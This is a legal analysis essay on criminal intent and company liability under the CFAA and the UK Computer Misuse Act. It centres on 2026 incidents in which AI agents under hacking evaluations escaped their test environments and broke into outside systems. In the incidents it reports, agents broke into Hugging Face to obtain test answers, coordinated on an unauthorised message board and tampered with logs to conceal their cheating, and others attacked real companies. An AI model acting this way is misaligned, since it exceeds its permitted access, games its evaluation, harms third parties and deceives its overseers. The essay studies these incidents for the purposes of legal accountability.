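# Criminal intent and the liability of technology companies for harms they did not intend

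## What makes a harm a crime, and the 2026 break-ins by AI agents

Criminal law punishes conduct that a society condemns, and for serious offences it normally requires that the offender had a guilty state of mind when they acted. Courts in the United States and England convict companies as well as people, for crimes including bribery, environmental offences and manslaughter. The requirement of a guilty mind is hard to apply to technology companies, because nobody at the company wanted most of the harm its products do. Whether such a harm is a crime depends on what the people involved intended, knew, foresaw or failed to notice, and on which of those states of mind the offence requires. In the summer of 2026, several AI developers admitted that software they were testing had broken into other organisations' computers without anyone telling it to. The largest of these break-ins, at the company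 Hugging Face, is a useful case for examining how the law's concepts apply.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In mid-July 2026, its security team found an intruder in part of its production systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said the intruder had moved through the company's internal systems over a weekend and gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company concluded that AI agents (AI systems that take a series of actions on computers or networks with little or no human direction) had run the whole campaign, but it did not know whose agents they were. It reported the break-in to law enforcement.

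The agents were OpenAI's. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that it had been testing several models on ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that OpenAI never meant to release. To measure the models' full capability, OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse hacking tasks and had left off the filters that block hacking in its public products. The test environment was supposed to keep the agents off the open internet, but they got out, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them.

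The victim noticed first. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the company's own security alert to 19 July and the discovery of the link to Hugging Face to 20 July, by which time Hugging Face had already removed the intruder and published its account. (OpenAI had also missed earlier warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).)

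The first reports suggested that one or two agents were involved. In its post about the attack, Hugging Face reported a log of more than 17,000 recorded events, which is probably a minimum, since it also described tens of thousands of automated actions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, later investigated with the research group Redwood Research and found that far more agents had taken part. Its president, Chris Painter, presented the figures to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September (Liu 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the evaluation. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board that nobody had authorised and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face. The attack lasted six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly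 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). On the board, the agents divided up the work and asked one another for help. Painter testified that they also spent days trying to conceal their cheating, including by interfering with logs.

The break-ins did real but limited damage. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. Some agents copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in outside forensic specialists, but it found no tampering with the public models its users download. None of the accounts reports any physical injury.

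### The disclosures that followed

OpenAI's announcement led other developers to check their own records. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude had entered the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, gives a rather different account from OpenAI's. Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside firm that helped run the tests, Claude did have access, and it attacked real computers while treating them as part of the exercise. In the worst case it reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's live data. One older model continued after recognising that its target was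 real, but the newest of the three models stopped. Two of the organisations had not noticed the break-ins until Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

Meta disclosed an intrusion in early August and, as CTV News reported, also attributed it to an error by Irregular. Google was the last to disclose, confirming on 18 September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, also during a test run by Irregular. According to Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, the fictional company that Gemini was supposed to attack had the same name as a real one, and the model stopped once it detected that it had reached real companies. Google had known since late July but said nothing until journalists asked. Wu (2026), in *谷歌承认其AI模型在安全测试中侵入三家公司系统*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, gives Google's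 explanation that the model had done no damage, so the company saw no need to volunteer the information.

Most of these facts come from the companies involved, which might one day have to defend their conduct. James Mickens, a Harvard computer scientist, said in the Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* in August that OpenAI's and Anthropic's explanations were plausible but that outsiders could not fully verify them. METR's investigation has since provided some of the missing evidence about OpenAI. A prosecutor might obtain more by compelling documents and testimony.

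### Why an agent is not an employee

At the September hearing Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, said that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports would make them "read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt" (quoted in full in Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). The remark is fair, even in its mention of a confession, because OpenAI published extracts from the reasoning that its agents wrote out as they worked. In one extract, an agent describes the attack as arguably unauthorised and then returns to solving its task. A prosecutor who found the same passage in an employee's notebook would need little other evidence.

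The substitution is effective rhetoric, but it fails in law because of how the law defines a crime. Every offence has a conduct element (*actus reus*), which is the act, omission or result that the law forbids. Nearly every serious offence also has a mental element (*mens rea*), which Just Security's *Artificial Guilt*, a guide for legal practitioners, describes as the accused's state of mind at the time of the act, so someone who learns on Sunday what his software did the previous weekend did not know it at the relevant time. Some offences are also result crimes, which are complete only when the conduct has caused a stated harm. Homicide, for example, requires a death. Perjury, by contrast, is complete once the witness has lied under oath, even if nobody believes the lie. The prosecution must prove every element beyond reasonable doubt against a legal person, meaning a human being or an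 organisation, such as a company, that the law treats as capable of holding rights and answering charges.

An employee who broke into Hugging Face would meet every requirement for a crime, because he is a legal person who did the act and knew he had no permission. In the agents' break-in, these requirements are split between different parties. The agents carried it out, and any awareness they had is in their written reasoning, but no court can try them. OpenAI and its staff are legal persons, but the staff ran a test on the company's own machines, which is lawful, and according to public accounts none of them knew of the attack while it was happening. A prosecutor cannot simply combine the agents' reasoning with the company's legal personality, because the rules that attribute a state of mind to a company start from a human being who had one.

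Using a machine to commit a crime does not give a person immunity. A man who trains a dog to steal purses is a thief, and the people behind a criminal hacking bot can face charges for what the bot does, as Johnson points out. But in those cases a person wanted the crime committed and used the dog or the bot to do it. No one has shown that anyone at OpenAI or the other developers directed or even suggested the intrusions.

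*Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) concludes that the conduct was criminal in substance but beyond the law's reach. That is right about the agents' conduct but perhaps too hasty about the company's. A prosecutor could charge the humans, or the company through them, for how they set up and ran the test, without proving anything about the agents' minds. In *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026), Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, says the Justice Department has statutes it could use against a company that tested its agents recklessly. Such a charge would require an offence for which recklessness is enough.

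### Civil claims over the same events

Many of those angered by the break-ins demanded that the companies pay. Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing, said that whoever breaks a thing pays for it. That is a principle of civil law, under which liability is much easier to prove than under criminal law. The claimant, usually the injured party, has to show only that its case is more likely true than not. In an ordinary negligence claim, it must show that the defendant took less than reasonable care and that damage resulted, but it need not prove that anyone intended or even noticed anything. Some activities carry liability without any fault at all. The keeper of a tiger, for example, is liable for the harm it does, however secure the cage. Slabe cites a proposal by the legal scholar Gabriel Weil to treat the development of the most advanced AI in the same way.

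Civil cases over the Hugging Face break-in have begun, but Hugging Face did not bring them and chose to work with OpenAI on the repairs. On 29 September an advocacy group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. The group seeks no money, only an order barring the company and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit", Liu reports. The state of California also sued in November, alleging that OpenAI had lost control of its agents at least 80 times, according to YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026). Because the state's suit is civil, OpenAI would not be convicted of a crime even if the court accepted the allegation in full.

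The state controls a prosecution, so neither the victim's goodwill towards the accused nor a private settlement stops it. In Slabe's account, a prosecution goes beyond a civil judgment by adding public condemnation and orders that can restrain a company or put it on probation under a supervised compliance programme. These heavier consequences are the usual justification for the higher burden of proof and the requirement of a guilty mind. By 24 September the FBI had not publicly announced an investigation into any of the AI break-ins.

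### The mental states, from purpose to strict liability

The standard American terms for criminal intent come from the Model Penal Code. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published the code in 1962 as a template, and most US states drew on it when they rewrote their criminal codes. Federal law never adopted it, but federal judges borrow its terms. Section 2.02 replaced many older terms, such as "malice" and "wantonness", with four mental states, ranked from most to least blameworthy. English law has no such code and takes its equivalent terms from individual statutes and judgments.

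To see the differences, suppose a company tests a capable model with reduced safeguards. The agents escape and disable an ambulance service's dispatch system, and a patient dies waiting for help. If the prosecution can show that the test caused the death, what must it also prove about the mental state of the company's staff?

**Purpose**, which most criminal offences do not require, means consciously aiming to bring about the result. For a death, someone on the staff must have run the test in order to kill. An engineer who wanted the agents to break into the ambulance service, perhaps to show off what they could do, had the purpose of breaking in but not of causing a death. English lawyers call this level direct intention, and in English law an intention to cause really serious injury is enough for murder. Kash Patel, the FBI's director, was describing purpose when he told Congress in September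 that the bureau should pursue people who create rogue models with the intention of committing a crime.

**Knowledge** of a result means being aware that it is practically certain. Here the staff watch the dispatch system go down, understand that someone will now die, and let the test continue because the data are interesting, though they may regret the death. In England, since *R v Woollin* (1998), a jury may find that a defendant intended a death he saw as virtually certain, whether or not he wanted it. "Intent" in an English statute can therefore cover both purpose and knowledge, which the Model Penal Code separates. Knowledge of a fact, such as whether the ambulance service is real or simulated, means awareness of it, and American courts extend this to wilful blindness. A manager who suspects that the target is real and orders his team not to check, so that he can say he never knew, is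 still treated as knowing.

**Recklessness** is the conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk. The staff need not expect the harm, but they must be aware of the risk. A manager could be reckless about a death if an engineer warned in writing that the agents could reach outside systems, including emergency services, and that people could die, and the manager read the warning but started the test anyway to meet a deadline. A manager who foresaw only that the agents might get out and deface a website would not be. Under the Code, ignoring the risk must also be a gross departure from what a law-abiding person would do. The purpose of the conduct is considered too, so a company could argue in its defense that it was testing for safety. Under English law since *R v G* (2003), a defendant is reckless if he was aware of the risk and it was unreasonable to take it in the circumstances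 known to him; the risk need not be "substantial". Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, told Tucker that an owner who leaves a tiger's cage unlocked is responsible because he knew what the tiger could do. In a criminal court, unlike a civil one, both the unlocked cage and the owner's knowledge matter.

**Gross negligence** requires no awareness of the risk. It would apply if nobody at the company thought about outside systems, any competent team would have, and the failure was far worse than an ordinary lapse. The Model Penal Code calls this mental state "negligence" and many state codes call it "criminal negligence", so it is easily confused with civil negligence. The Code's definition is much harder to meet than the civil one, because the failure to see the risk must be a gross deviation from reasonable care. English law uses gross negligence chiefly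 in manslaughter, where, under *R v Adomako* (1994), the jury decides whether the conduct was bad enough to be criminal.

Under **strict liability**, the prosecution need not prove a mental state for at least one element of the offence. If a statute made it an offence to operate an AI system that disables an emergency service, and required nothing more, a company would be guilty even if its staff had taken every precaution known to the industry. Courts in both countries resist reading serious offences this way. The US Supreme Court has largely confined strict criminal liability to regulatory offences with modest penalties, as Slabe notes, and English judges have presumed since *Sweet v Parsley* (1969) that Parliament intends an offence to require a guilty mind unless it makes the contrary clear.

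Homicide law grades these levels of blame into separate offences. Under the Model Penal Code, a killing with purpose or knowledge is murder. A reckless killing is manslaughter, or murder if the recklessness shows extreme indifference to human life, and a negligent killing is negligent homicide. If a neighbour had driven the patient to hospital in time, nobody could be charged with homicide, even though the staff's states of mind would be the same. The engineer who wanted a death may still be guilty of attempted murder, and under the Code so may colleagues who were sure that a death would follow. The manager who ignored the warning and the team that never thought about the danger would not be guilty of an attempt, so any crime they committed would have to be one that does not require a death.

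### One offence, several mental states

The hypothetical so far has concerned only one element, the death. Most offences have several, and the law can require a different mental state for each. In *United States v. Feola* (1975), which concerned the federal crime of assaulting a federal officer, the defendants had attacked undercover drug agents without knowing who they were. The Supreme Court held that the prosecution had to prove they intended an assault, but did not have to prove knowledge or any other mental state as to whether the victims were officers.

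Whether a company acted intentionally therefore depends on which act or result is in question. OpenAI's staff intended to run the test and to reduce its safeguards. By every account so far, they did not intend their agents to enter Hugging Face's servers. If a statute required intent only for operating the system, and recklessness for the intrusion that followed, a trial would centre on OpenAI's preparations. The main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, instead requires knowledge or intent for the unauthorised access itself.

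## Intent and knowledge: why hacking laws fit badly when an AI agent breaks in

Congress wrote the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) in the 1980s for people who break into computers. It also applies to companies, because its definition of "person" includes corporations. It covers almost any computer on the internet, including many abroad. But OpenAI would be hard to charge under the act for what its agents did at Hugging Face, because the act requires one mental state for the break-in and often a different one for the harm that follows.

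### What each offence requires

Subsection (a)(2) covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and obtains information from it. The prosecution need not prove any damage, so copying Hugging Face's private data would be enough. Subsection (a)(4), which covers fraud, requires that the offender knowingly access a computer without authorisation, intend to defraud, and obtain something of value. This is the least promising charge because, although OpenAI's agents were cheating on a test, nobody has suggested that the staff intended to defraud anyone.

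The three offences in subsection (a)(5) concern damage, which the U.S. Code defines as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. Altering a log is damage under this definition, while reading a file probably is not. The table lists the mental states and maximum prison terms for a first offence. The terms shown for (a)(5)(A) and (B) apply only if the harm reaches certain thresholds.

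| Offence | Mental state for the access | Mental state for the damage | Maximum term |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(2): obtaining information | Intent | No damage needed | 1 year; 5 years if, for example, the motive was commercial |
| (a)(4): fraud | Knowledge, with intent to defraud | No damage needed | 5 years |
| (a)(5)(A): damage by transmitting code | No access needed, but the offender must knowingly transmit a program or command | Intent | 10 years; up to life if the offender knowingly or recklessly causes a death |
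| (a)(5)(B): reckless damage | Intent | Recklessness | 5 years |
| (a)(5)(C): other damage and loss | Intent | None | 1 year |

In (a)(5)(B), the word "recklessly" applies only to the damage, so testing dangerous agents carelessly is not enough to make a company guilty. The Ninth Circuit's *Reckless Damage to a Protected Computer* (2019) is a model jury instruction for the federal courts of several western states, including California, where OpenAI has its headquarters. Under it, jurors must find that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation and, as a result, recklessly impaired data or a system. A hacker who breaks into a hospital's network to look around and carelessly crashes a server is guilty. If a company carelessly lets its agents break into the same network, the jury must acquit it, however reckless it was about the server, because it did not intentionally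 access anything.

Even (a)(5)(C), which imposes strict liability for the damage, requires intentional access. The act is therefore severe on people who break in deliberately but lenient on those who do so by accident. Congress chose this in 1986, when it replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in (a)(2) and used the same word in the new damage offence. The Senate Judiciary Committee wanted to exclude "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access, particularly by people who stumble into someone else's files. A court would struggle to interpret the act as covering careless access, even though the committee was not thinking of software that picks its own targets.

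The prosecution must usually also prove a mental state about the lack of permission. Kerr (2003), in *Cybercrime's Scope*, observed that most such laws require the offender to know both that he is accessing a computer and that he has no authorisation. When defendants had disputed their mental state in court, they had argued about the damage rather than the access, since someone who has guessed a password can hardly say he got in by mistake. Judges have therefore had little occasion to decide what intentional access requires, and a case against an AI developer would probably depend on that issue.

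### The Justice Department's charging policy

Under the Department of Justice's May 2022 policy on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, federal prosecutors also may charge a defendant with access without authorisation only if he knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. He need not have known that it was illegal. Prosecutors can prove what he knew from a security barrier he got past, a written warning, or his own words and behaviour.

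OpenAI's staff would therefore have had to know in July that the agents were inside somebody else's servers. The company says they made the connection too late for that. If an engineer had noticed on the first day and let the agents continue, a prosecutor would have a much stronger case, at least over what the agents did from then on. The case against Anthropic is even weaker, because the tests that went wrong were supposed to have no internet access.

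The policy also tells prosecutors to decline cases of good-faith security research, which it defines as access solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a manner designed to avoid harm. OpenAI was doing research on security, but its agents entered Hugging Face to find the answers to a test. This part of the policy would therefore give OpenAI little protection if a prosecutor could prove intentional access. In any case, the policy is internal guidance, which a defendant cannot enforce in court.

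### The argument that the company is guilty anyway

Some lawyers and programmers think that a company in OpenAI's position could still be guilty. Their arguments can be combined into a single case:

1. The company deliberately started software whose task was to break into computers.
2. Whoever releases such software accesses every computer that it enters.
3. Whoever commits an offence through an agent that cannot itself be guilty is as guilty as if he had done the act in person.
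4. The company's choices in training the agents and setting up the test show that it intended the break-in.
5. The company therefore accessed Hugging Face's computers intentionally, and it committed the (a)(5)(B) offence if it was reckless about the damage.

OpenAI's own description of the test establishes the first step. The next three need closer examination.

#### Releasing a program as access

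The best authority for treating the release of software as access is the Second Circuit's *United States v. Morris* (1991). Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, wanted to expose weak security on computer networks. In November 1988 he released a worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to another. He meant it to spread widely without slowing anything down, so he programmed it to check whether a machine already had a copy. He feared that other programmers would fake a "yes" to keep it out, so he had it copy itself anyway every seventh time it got that answer. The worm made the check far more often than he expected. Machines crashed at universities, military sites and medical research centres, and dealing with the worm cost each site from $200 to more than $53,000.

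Morris argued on appeal that the government should have had to prove he intended the damage. The court disagreed, holding that "intentionally" applied only to the access. It treated the worm's entry into each machine as access by Morris, although he played no part in those entries after releasing the program. This supports the second step of the argument, because if a worm's entry counts as access by its author, an agent's entry could count as access by the company running it.

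More recent litigation suggests that liability may depend on who runs the agent. In March 2026 a federal court barred the AI company Perplexity from using its browser agent to help customers shop on Amazon, as Zefang Wu (2026) recounts in a commentary for the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*. Ropes & Gray's *In Law360, Attorneys Examine What Amazon v. Perplexity Decision Means* (2026), a law firm's summary of a decision in the dispute, highlights the technical question of whether the AI or the user's own device contacts the outside server. A developer whose customers run its agents on their own computers might use this distinction to deny that it accessed anything. OpenAI would find that argument difficult to make because it was running the agents itself.

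*Morris* is much less helpful to a prosecutor on intent. Morris designed the worm to enter computers where he had no account, by guessing passwords among other methods. He was wrong about how much damage it would do, but he meant it to get in. No one has shown that OpenAI's staff meant their AI agent to break in.

Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) rely too heavily on *Morris* in *AI Gone Rogue*, a note to their law firm's clients. They stress that the worm spread without further direction from its creator, and they suggest that testing a capable hacking model with its safeguards off could be reckless under (a)(5)(B). They also cite *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), in which a court allowed a customer's claim under the act to proceed after a remote software update caused unintended damage to a car. But in both cases the defendant intended the software to reach the machine and only the damage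 was unplanned, so neither shows how a court could convict when the access itself was unplanned.

Their suggestion that victims could sue under the act has the same problem. A civil claim requires a violation of the act, including the mental state, and the act expressly bars claims for the negligent design of software.

#### Acting through an innocent agent

Criminal law has long covered people who use an unwitting person to commit a crime. If a man gives a child a poisoned drink to take to his rival and the rival dies, the man has committed murder. The child, whom lawyers call an innocent agent, is not guilty of any crime. The federal version of the rule, section 2(b) of title 18, applies to anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done" that would be an offence if he did it himself.

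The wording of section 2(b) does not require a human being to do the act. The U.S. Code's notes to *Principals* refer to an "innocent agent or instrumentality", and an AI agent could be either. A prosecutor relying on section 2(b) would not have to settle whether the AI agent had a mind. The neighbouring rule on aiding and abetting is less useful here because it requires the defendant to have helped a guilty principal offender.

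*United States v. McGee* (2002) shows how section 2(b) works. Malcom McGee drove Ramona Hampton to a bus station, and while they were buying her ticket, someone put the drug PCP in her luggage. She noticed that her bag was heavier and locked, and McGee told her she did not want to know what was in it. Police later found the drug. McGee argued that he could not be guilty of causing her to possess drugs with intent to distribute them, because she had no such intent. The appeals court upheld his conviction on that charge because only McGee's state of mind mattered.

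The same reasoning works against a prosecutor in the Hugging Face case. If the intermediary's state of mind is irrelevant, the prosecutor cannot use the agents' written reasoning to supply the intent that the staff lacked. The Congressional Research Service's *Accomplices, Aiding and Abetting, and the Like* (2020) explains that the defendant must both purposefully cause the act and have the intent that the underlying offence requires. Congress added the word "willfully" in 1951. One theory is that it did so because Judge Learned Hand had complained that the provision contained no mental element.

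A prosecutor might point to the Ninth Circuit's model instruction *Aiding and Abetting*, which lets jurors convict someone who "puts in motion" an essential part of an offence. OpenAI did put the agents in motion. But the instruction also requires the defendant to have willfully caused the criminal act, and OpenAI willfully caused only a test. The advocacy group suing OpenAI says in its complaint that the company "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). Even if a civil court accepts that, its ruling would not show that OpenAI intended the conduct.

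#### Design choices as evidence of intent

Juries usually infer intent from what people did, because defendants rarely state it. In *Why aren't AI companies being charged for hacking?*, mortoray (2026), a programmer, uses this to argue that the developers "absolutely intended" the break-ins. mortoray points out that a company chooses its model's training material, the answers it rewards, the tools and internet access it provides, and the settings that limit what the model can do. Developers that promote their models' security skills have decided to build something that can break into computers. On this view, the break-ins follow foreseeably from those decisions, and calling them "emergent behaviour" is an excuse.

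The argument is right about what kind of evidence matters. If internal documents showed that a developer had rewarded its agents for escaping from test environments into real networks, and had then connected them to the internet to see what they would do, a jury could reasonably infer that the developer wanted them to break in. mortoray is also right that outsiders cannot check this while companies keep their training methods private, but prosecutors can demand the records.

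On the facts now public, though, the design choices support something less than intent. If the break-in was foreseeable, that points to negligence, or to recklessness if the company did foresee it. OpenAI reduced the safeguards, but it also tried to keep the agents off the internet, except for a link through software for downloading packages. That attempt suggests it did not want them to break into Hugging Face.

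mortoray also argues that intent transfers: someone who sets out to hack one system and ends up in another still intended to hack. This is plausible if entering the first system would also have been a crime. OpenAI intended its agents to attack targets that it had set up for the purpose and was entitled to attack. That is no more a criminal intent than a locksmith's intent to pick his own lock, so there is nothing to transfer to Hugging Face.

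The fifth step therefore does not follow. A court could well accept that the agents' access was the company's access, and that a company can commit a crime through software, but the prosecution would still have to prove that somebody at the company meant the agents to enter a computer without permission.

### Does a company know after several break-ins?

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, suggests a different approach for prosecutors. He told Johnson that only the first company to have such an incident could say it did not know its agents might behave this way. He argued that after a second, third or fourth break-in, another one would be at least "knowing".

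A company that has read about earlier break-ins knows only that its agents *can* break out, which falls short of practical certainty that they will. Similarly, the owner of a dog that has bitten four people in ten years knows that it is dangerous, but not that it will bite someone on this afternoon's walk. The argument is still attractive because it matches how people judge each other. After three bites, a dog owner can hardly call the next one a surprise.

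Anthropic reported three incidents in 141,006 test runs, or about one in every 47,000. Staff who knew that rate when they started another run would be aware of a risk, and might be reckless if they ignored it, but they would have good reason to expect no break-in. If a company instead restarted the same agents on the same task without closing the hole they had used the day before, the earlier break-in would be strong evidence that the staff knew it would happen again.

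Several of the break-ins happened before OpenAI's disclosure, and the developers did not necessarily know about them at the time. Anthropic, for example, found its own only afterwards. The public disclosures weaken the excuse of surprise mainly for later tests. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), a commentary by a British law firm, makes this point more cautiously than Kajunju. It predicts that the next organisation may find it harder to claim that it could not have foreseen the consequences.

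Even proof of knowledge might not be enough under the CFAA, because the offences in (a)(2), (a)(5)(B) and (a)(5)(C) require intentional access. A judge might hold that a person intends a result he knows is practically certain, as English courts allow juries to find. The defence would reply that Congress deliberately replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally", and that the Senate committee wanted prosecutions to focus on people with a "clear intent to enter" somebody else's files. Subsection (a)(4) uses "knowingly", but it also requires intent to defraud.

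### Does a company know when harm is a statistical certainty?

One run in 47,000 is a small risk, but developers carry out many runs. If each run independently had that chance of causing a break-in, the chance of at least one in another 141,006 runs would be about 95%. After half a million runs, it would be above 99.99%. The same reasoning applies to companies with very large numbers of customers. The maker of a popular chatbot may be certain that some user will come to harm after using it, which raises the question of whether the company causes that harm knowingly.

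In *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012), the legal scholar Kenneth Simons distinguished individualised knowledge, as when a driver knows he is about to hit the man in front of him, from statistical knowledge, as when a railway knows that over many years its trains will kill someone. He argued that the law is generally right not to treat statistical knowledge as equally blameworthy.

If statistical knowledge counted as knowledge of the death, a careful company could have a more serious mental state than a careless one simply because it was larger. With a hundred million customers, the careful company could be practically certain of a death, while the careless one, with fifty customers, would only be running a risk. Hospitals and vaccine makers would be in the same position as the careful company, since even excellent medical care kills someone when enough people receive it.

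But knowledge cannot depend on knowing who the victim will be. A terrorist who leaves a bomb in a crowded station knows that it will kill somebody, even if he has no idea whom. His single act makes a death practically certain, whereas the railway's certainty comes from adding up thousands of journeys, each very unlikely to kill anyone and most worth making.

OpenAI's test falls between these cases because the company launched about 10,000 agents in one evaluation. Suppose, for illustration, that each agent independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking into an outside system. The chance that at least one would do so is above 99.99%. A manager who knew the figure and started all the agents at once would resemble the bomber, at least in what they knew, while a manager who approved 10,000 separate tests over several years would be more like the railway. Prosecutors would have to show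 that someone at the company knew the risk per agent, and nobody has published evidence of that. But the example suggests that large automated tests could make statistical knowledge a more serious basis for prosecution than it has been for ordinary products.

### Wilful blindness

A company might try to protect itself by deliberately staying ignorant. American courts counter this by treating wilful blindness as knowledge, and the leading modern definition comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011). Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, wanted to make a deep fryer for an American customer. It bought one made by the French company SEB, choosing a model sold abroad that had no US patent markings, and copied everything except its appearance. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents but didn't tell him it had copied SEB's design, and he found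 no problem.

Under the Court's test, a defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. Pentalpha did both. The Supreme Court rejected the lower court's looser test, which required only deliberate indifference to a known risk, because it would have blurred the line between knowledge and recklessness. The case was civil, but the Court took the doctrine from criminal law. The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) noted that the Court's test could apply to every federal crime that requires knowledge.

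A test manager would meet both requirements if she saw unexplained traffic leaving the test environment, thought the agents were probably inside another company's network, and ordered her team to stop recording network activity until the test was over. A manager who never set up proper monitoring would not meet them, because she had no particular suspicion and took no step to avoid confirming one. Nor would a manager who left the logs unread because her team was short of time. Most of the failures that the developers have described so far, such as misconfigured environments and late reviews of records, look like these last two cases.

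Wilful blindness concerns facts that already exist, such as whether an agent is inside a stranger's server now. It fits poorly with a prediction about what the agents might do next week, which is still subject to the ordinary test of practical certainty. It also substitutes only for knowledge, so where the CFAA requires intentional access, a prosecutor who proved wilful blindness would still have to persuade the court that it amounted to intent.

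### The Computer Misuse Act in the United Kingdom

The Computer Misuse Act 1990 uses different wording but creates a similar obstacle. Under section 1, a person commits an offence if he causes a computer to perform a function with intent to secure access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. He need not have a particular computer in mind, so someone in England who released a worm like Morris's, wanting it to get in wherever it could, would be guilty. Mishcon de Reya concludes that section 1 does not appear to cover OpenAI's conduct, because the company did not intend unauthorised access.

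Section 3 is closer to (a)(5)(B). It applies to a person who does an act in relation to a computer, knowing that the act is unauthorised, and who intends to impair the computer's operation or is reckless about doing so. It expressly covers causing an act to be done, so a prosecutor would not need a separate rule about innocent agents. The maximum sentence is ten years, compared with two for section 1.

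Under section 3, recklessness about the damage is enough, but the defendant must know that the act is unauthorised. OpenAI's staff knew that they were starting a test, which they were entitled to do. They did not know of the agents' later acts, which were the unauthorised ones, so a prosecution would probably fail on this point.

English and American law could treat a team differently if it does not want its agents to tamper with outside systems but goes ahead, certain that they will. In England, that knowledge together with recklessness about impairment could be enough for section 3. In the United States, the defence could still argue that the team had not "intentionally" accessed anything. Section 3ZA, a more serious offence that Parliament added in 2015, covers unauthorised acts that cause serious damage or create a significant risk of it, but it also requires the offender to know that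 the act is unauthorised. Mishcon de Reya therefore sees a possible gap in the law and asks whether releasing a dangerous system recklessly or negligently should be a crime.

### What prosecutors have said and done

Most of the former federal officials who have commented publicly doubt that the CFAA fits. Leonard Bailey, who once headed the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit and helped develop its policy on good-faith research, told Johnson that he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge" under the present statute. Bailey was also unsure that amending it would help, since such laws are supposed to apply regardless of the technology involved. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, told Tucker that it would be a "pretty big stretch" to say that the companies intended the break-ins. Raj added that even if an agent did something intentionally, it would be hard to attribute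 that to the company.

Zweiback, the former cybercrime prosecutor, is more open to prosecution. He said that if a recklessly tested agent got loose and caused substantial damage, the department would have to decide whether to make an example of the company. Prosecutors have that discretion only if there is an offence to charge, and under the CFAA, reckless testing is not enough without intentional access.

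The officials now in charge have committed themselves to little. Todd Blanche, the attorney general, said that the department would investigate "if anyone associated with AI violates criminal law". Patel gave Senator Hawley a narrower answer, saying that the FBI focused on deliberately criminal models because of limited resources, and that it should not punish people who lawfully create something that a criminal later alters. That would protect a developer whose model was stolen or modified. His answer does not settle what should happen to a developer whose own test goes wrong, though such a company is plainly not his priority.

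On 2 June, seven weeks before OpenAI's disclosure, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which directs the attorney general to prioritise enforcing the CFAA and federal identity fraud and wire fraud laws against anyone who uses AI to access or damage a computer illegally. It specifically mentions people who use AI agents to obtain data unlawfully for later criminal use. Cohen and colleagues warn that, with the order in force, companies testing agents with reduced safeguards may face criminal exposure that did not exist a few months earlier. They are right only in the sense that an investigation may be more likely, because only Congress can change what prosecutors must prove.

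By early December 2026, no prosecutor had publicly announced a criminal charge over the break-ins, although OpenAI faced several inquiries. Hawley opened a congressional investigation in September (Solender and Curi, 2026, *Scoop*). Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, subpoenaed the company to find out whether its safety controls and oversight had broken state consumer protection law (Kanchwala, 2026, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). Baker (2026) reported on 2 November, in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, that the Delaware Department of Justice, which had approved OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit company a year earlier, had also served an investigative subpoena. A subpoena compels a company to hand over evidence but does not accuse it of a crime.

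Australia is investigating a separate incident in which an OpenAI agent entered a government health website in June and accessed files that were not public. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Faces Another 'Rogue' Agent Incident* (2026) reported in September that a task force was looking into it and that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, had called the delay in notifying the government unacceptable. Holmes's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Government, Prime Minister Says* reported that officials were also checking whether the agent had reached other government systems. If the inquiry became criminal, prosecutors would face a familiar problem, because Australia's basic offence of unauthorised access to restricted data, section 478.1 of its Criminal Code, requires that the person intended to cause the access and knew it was unauthorised.

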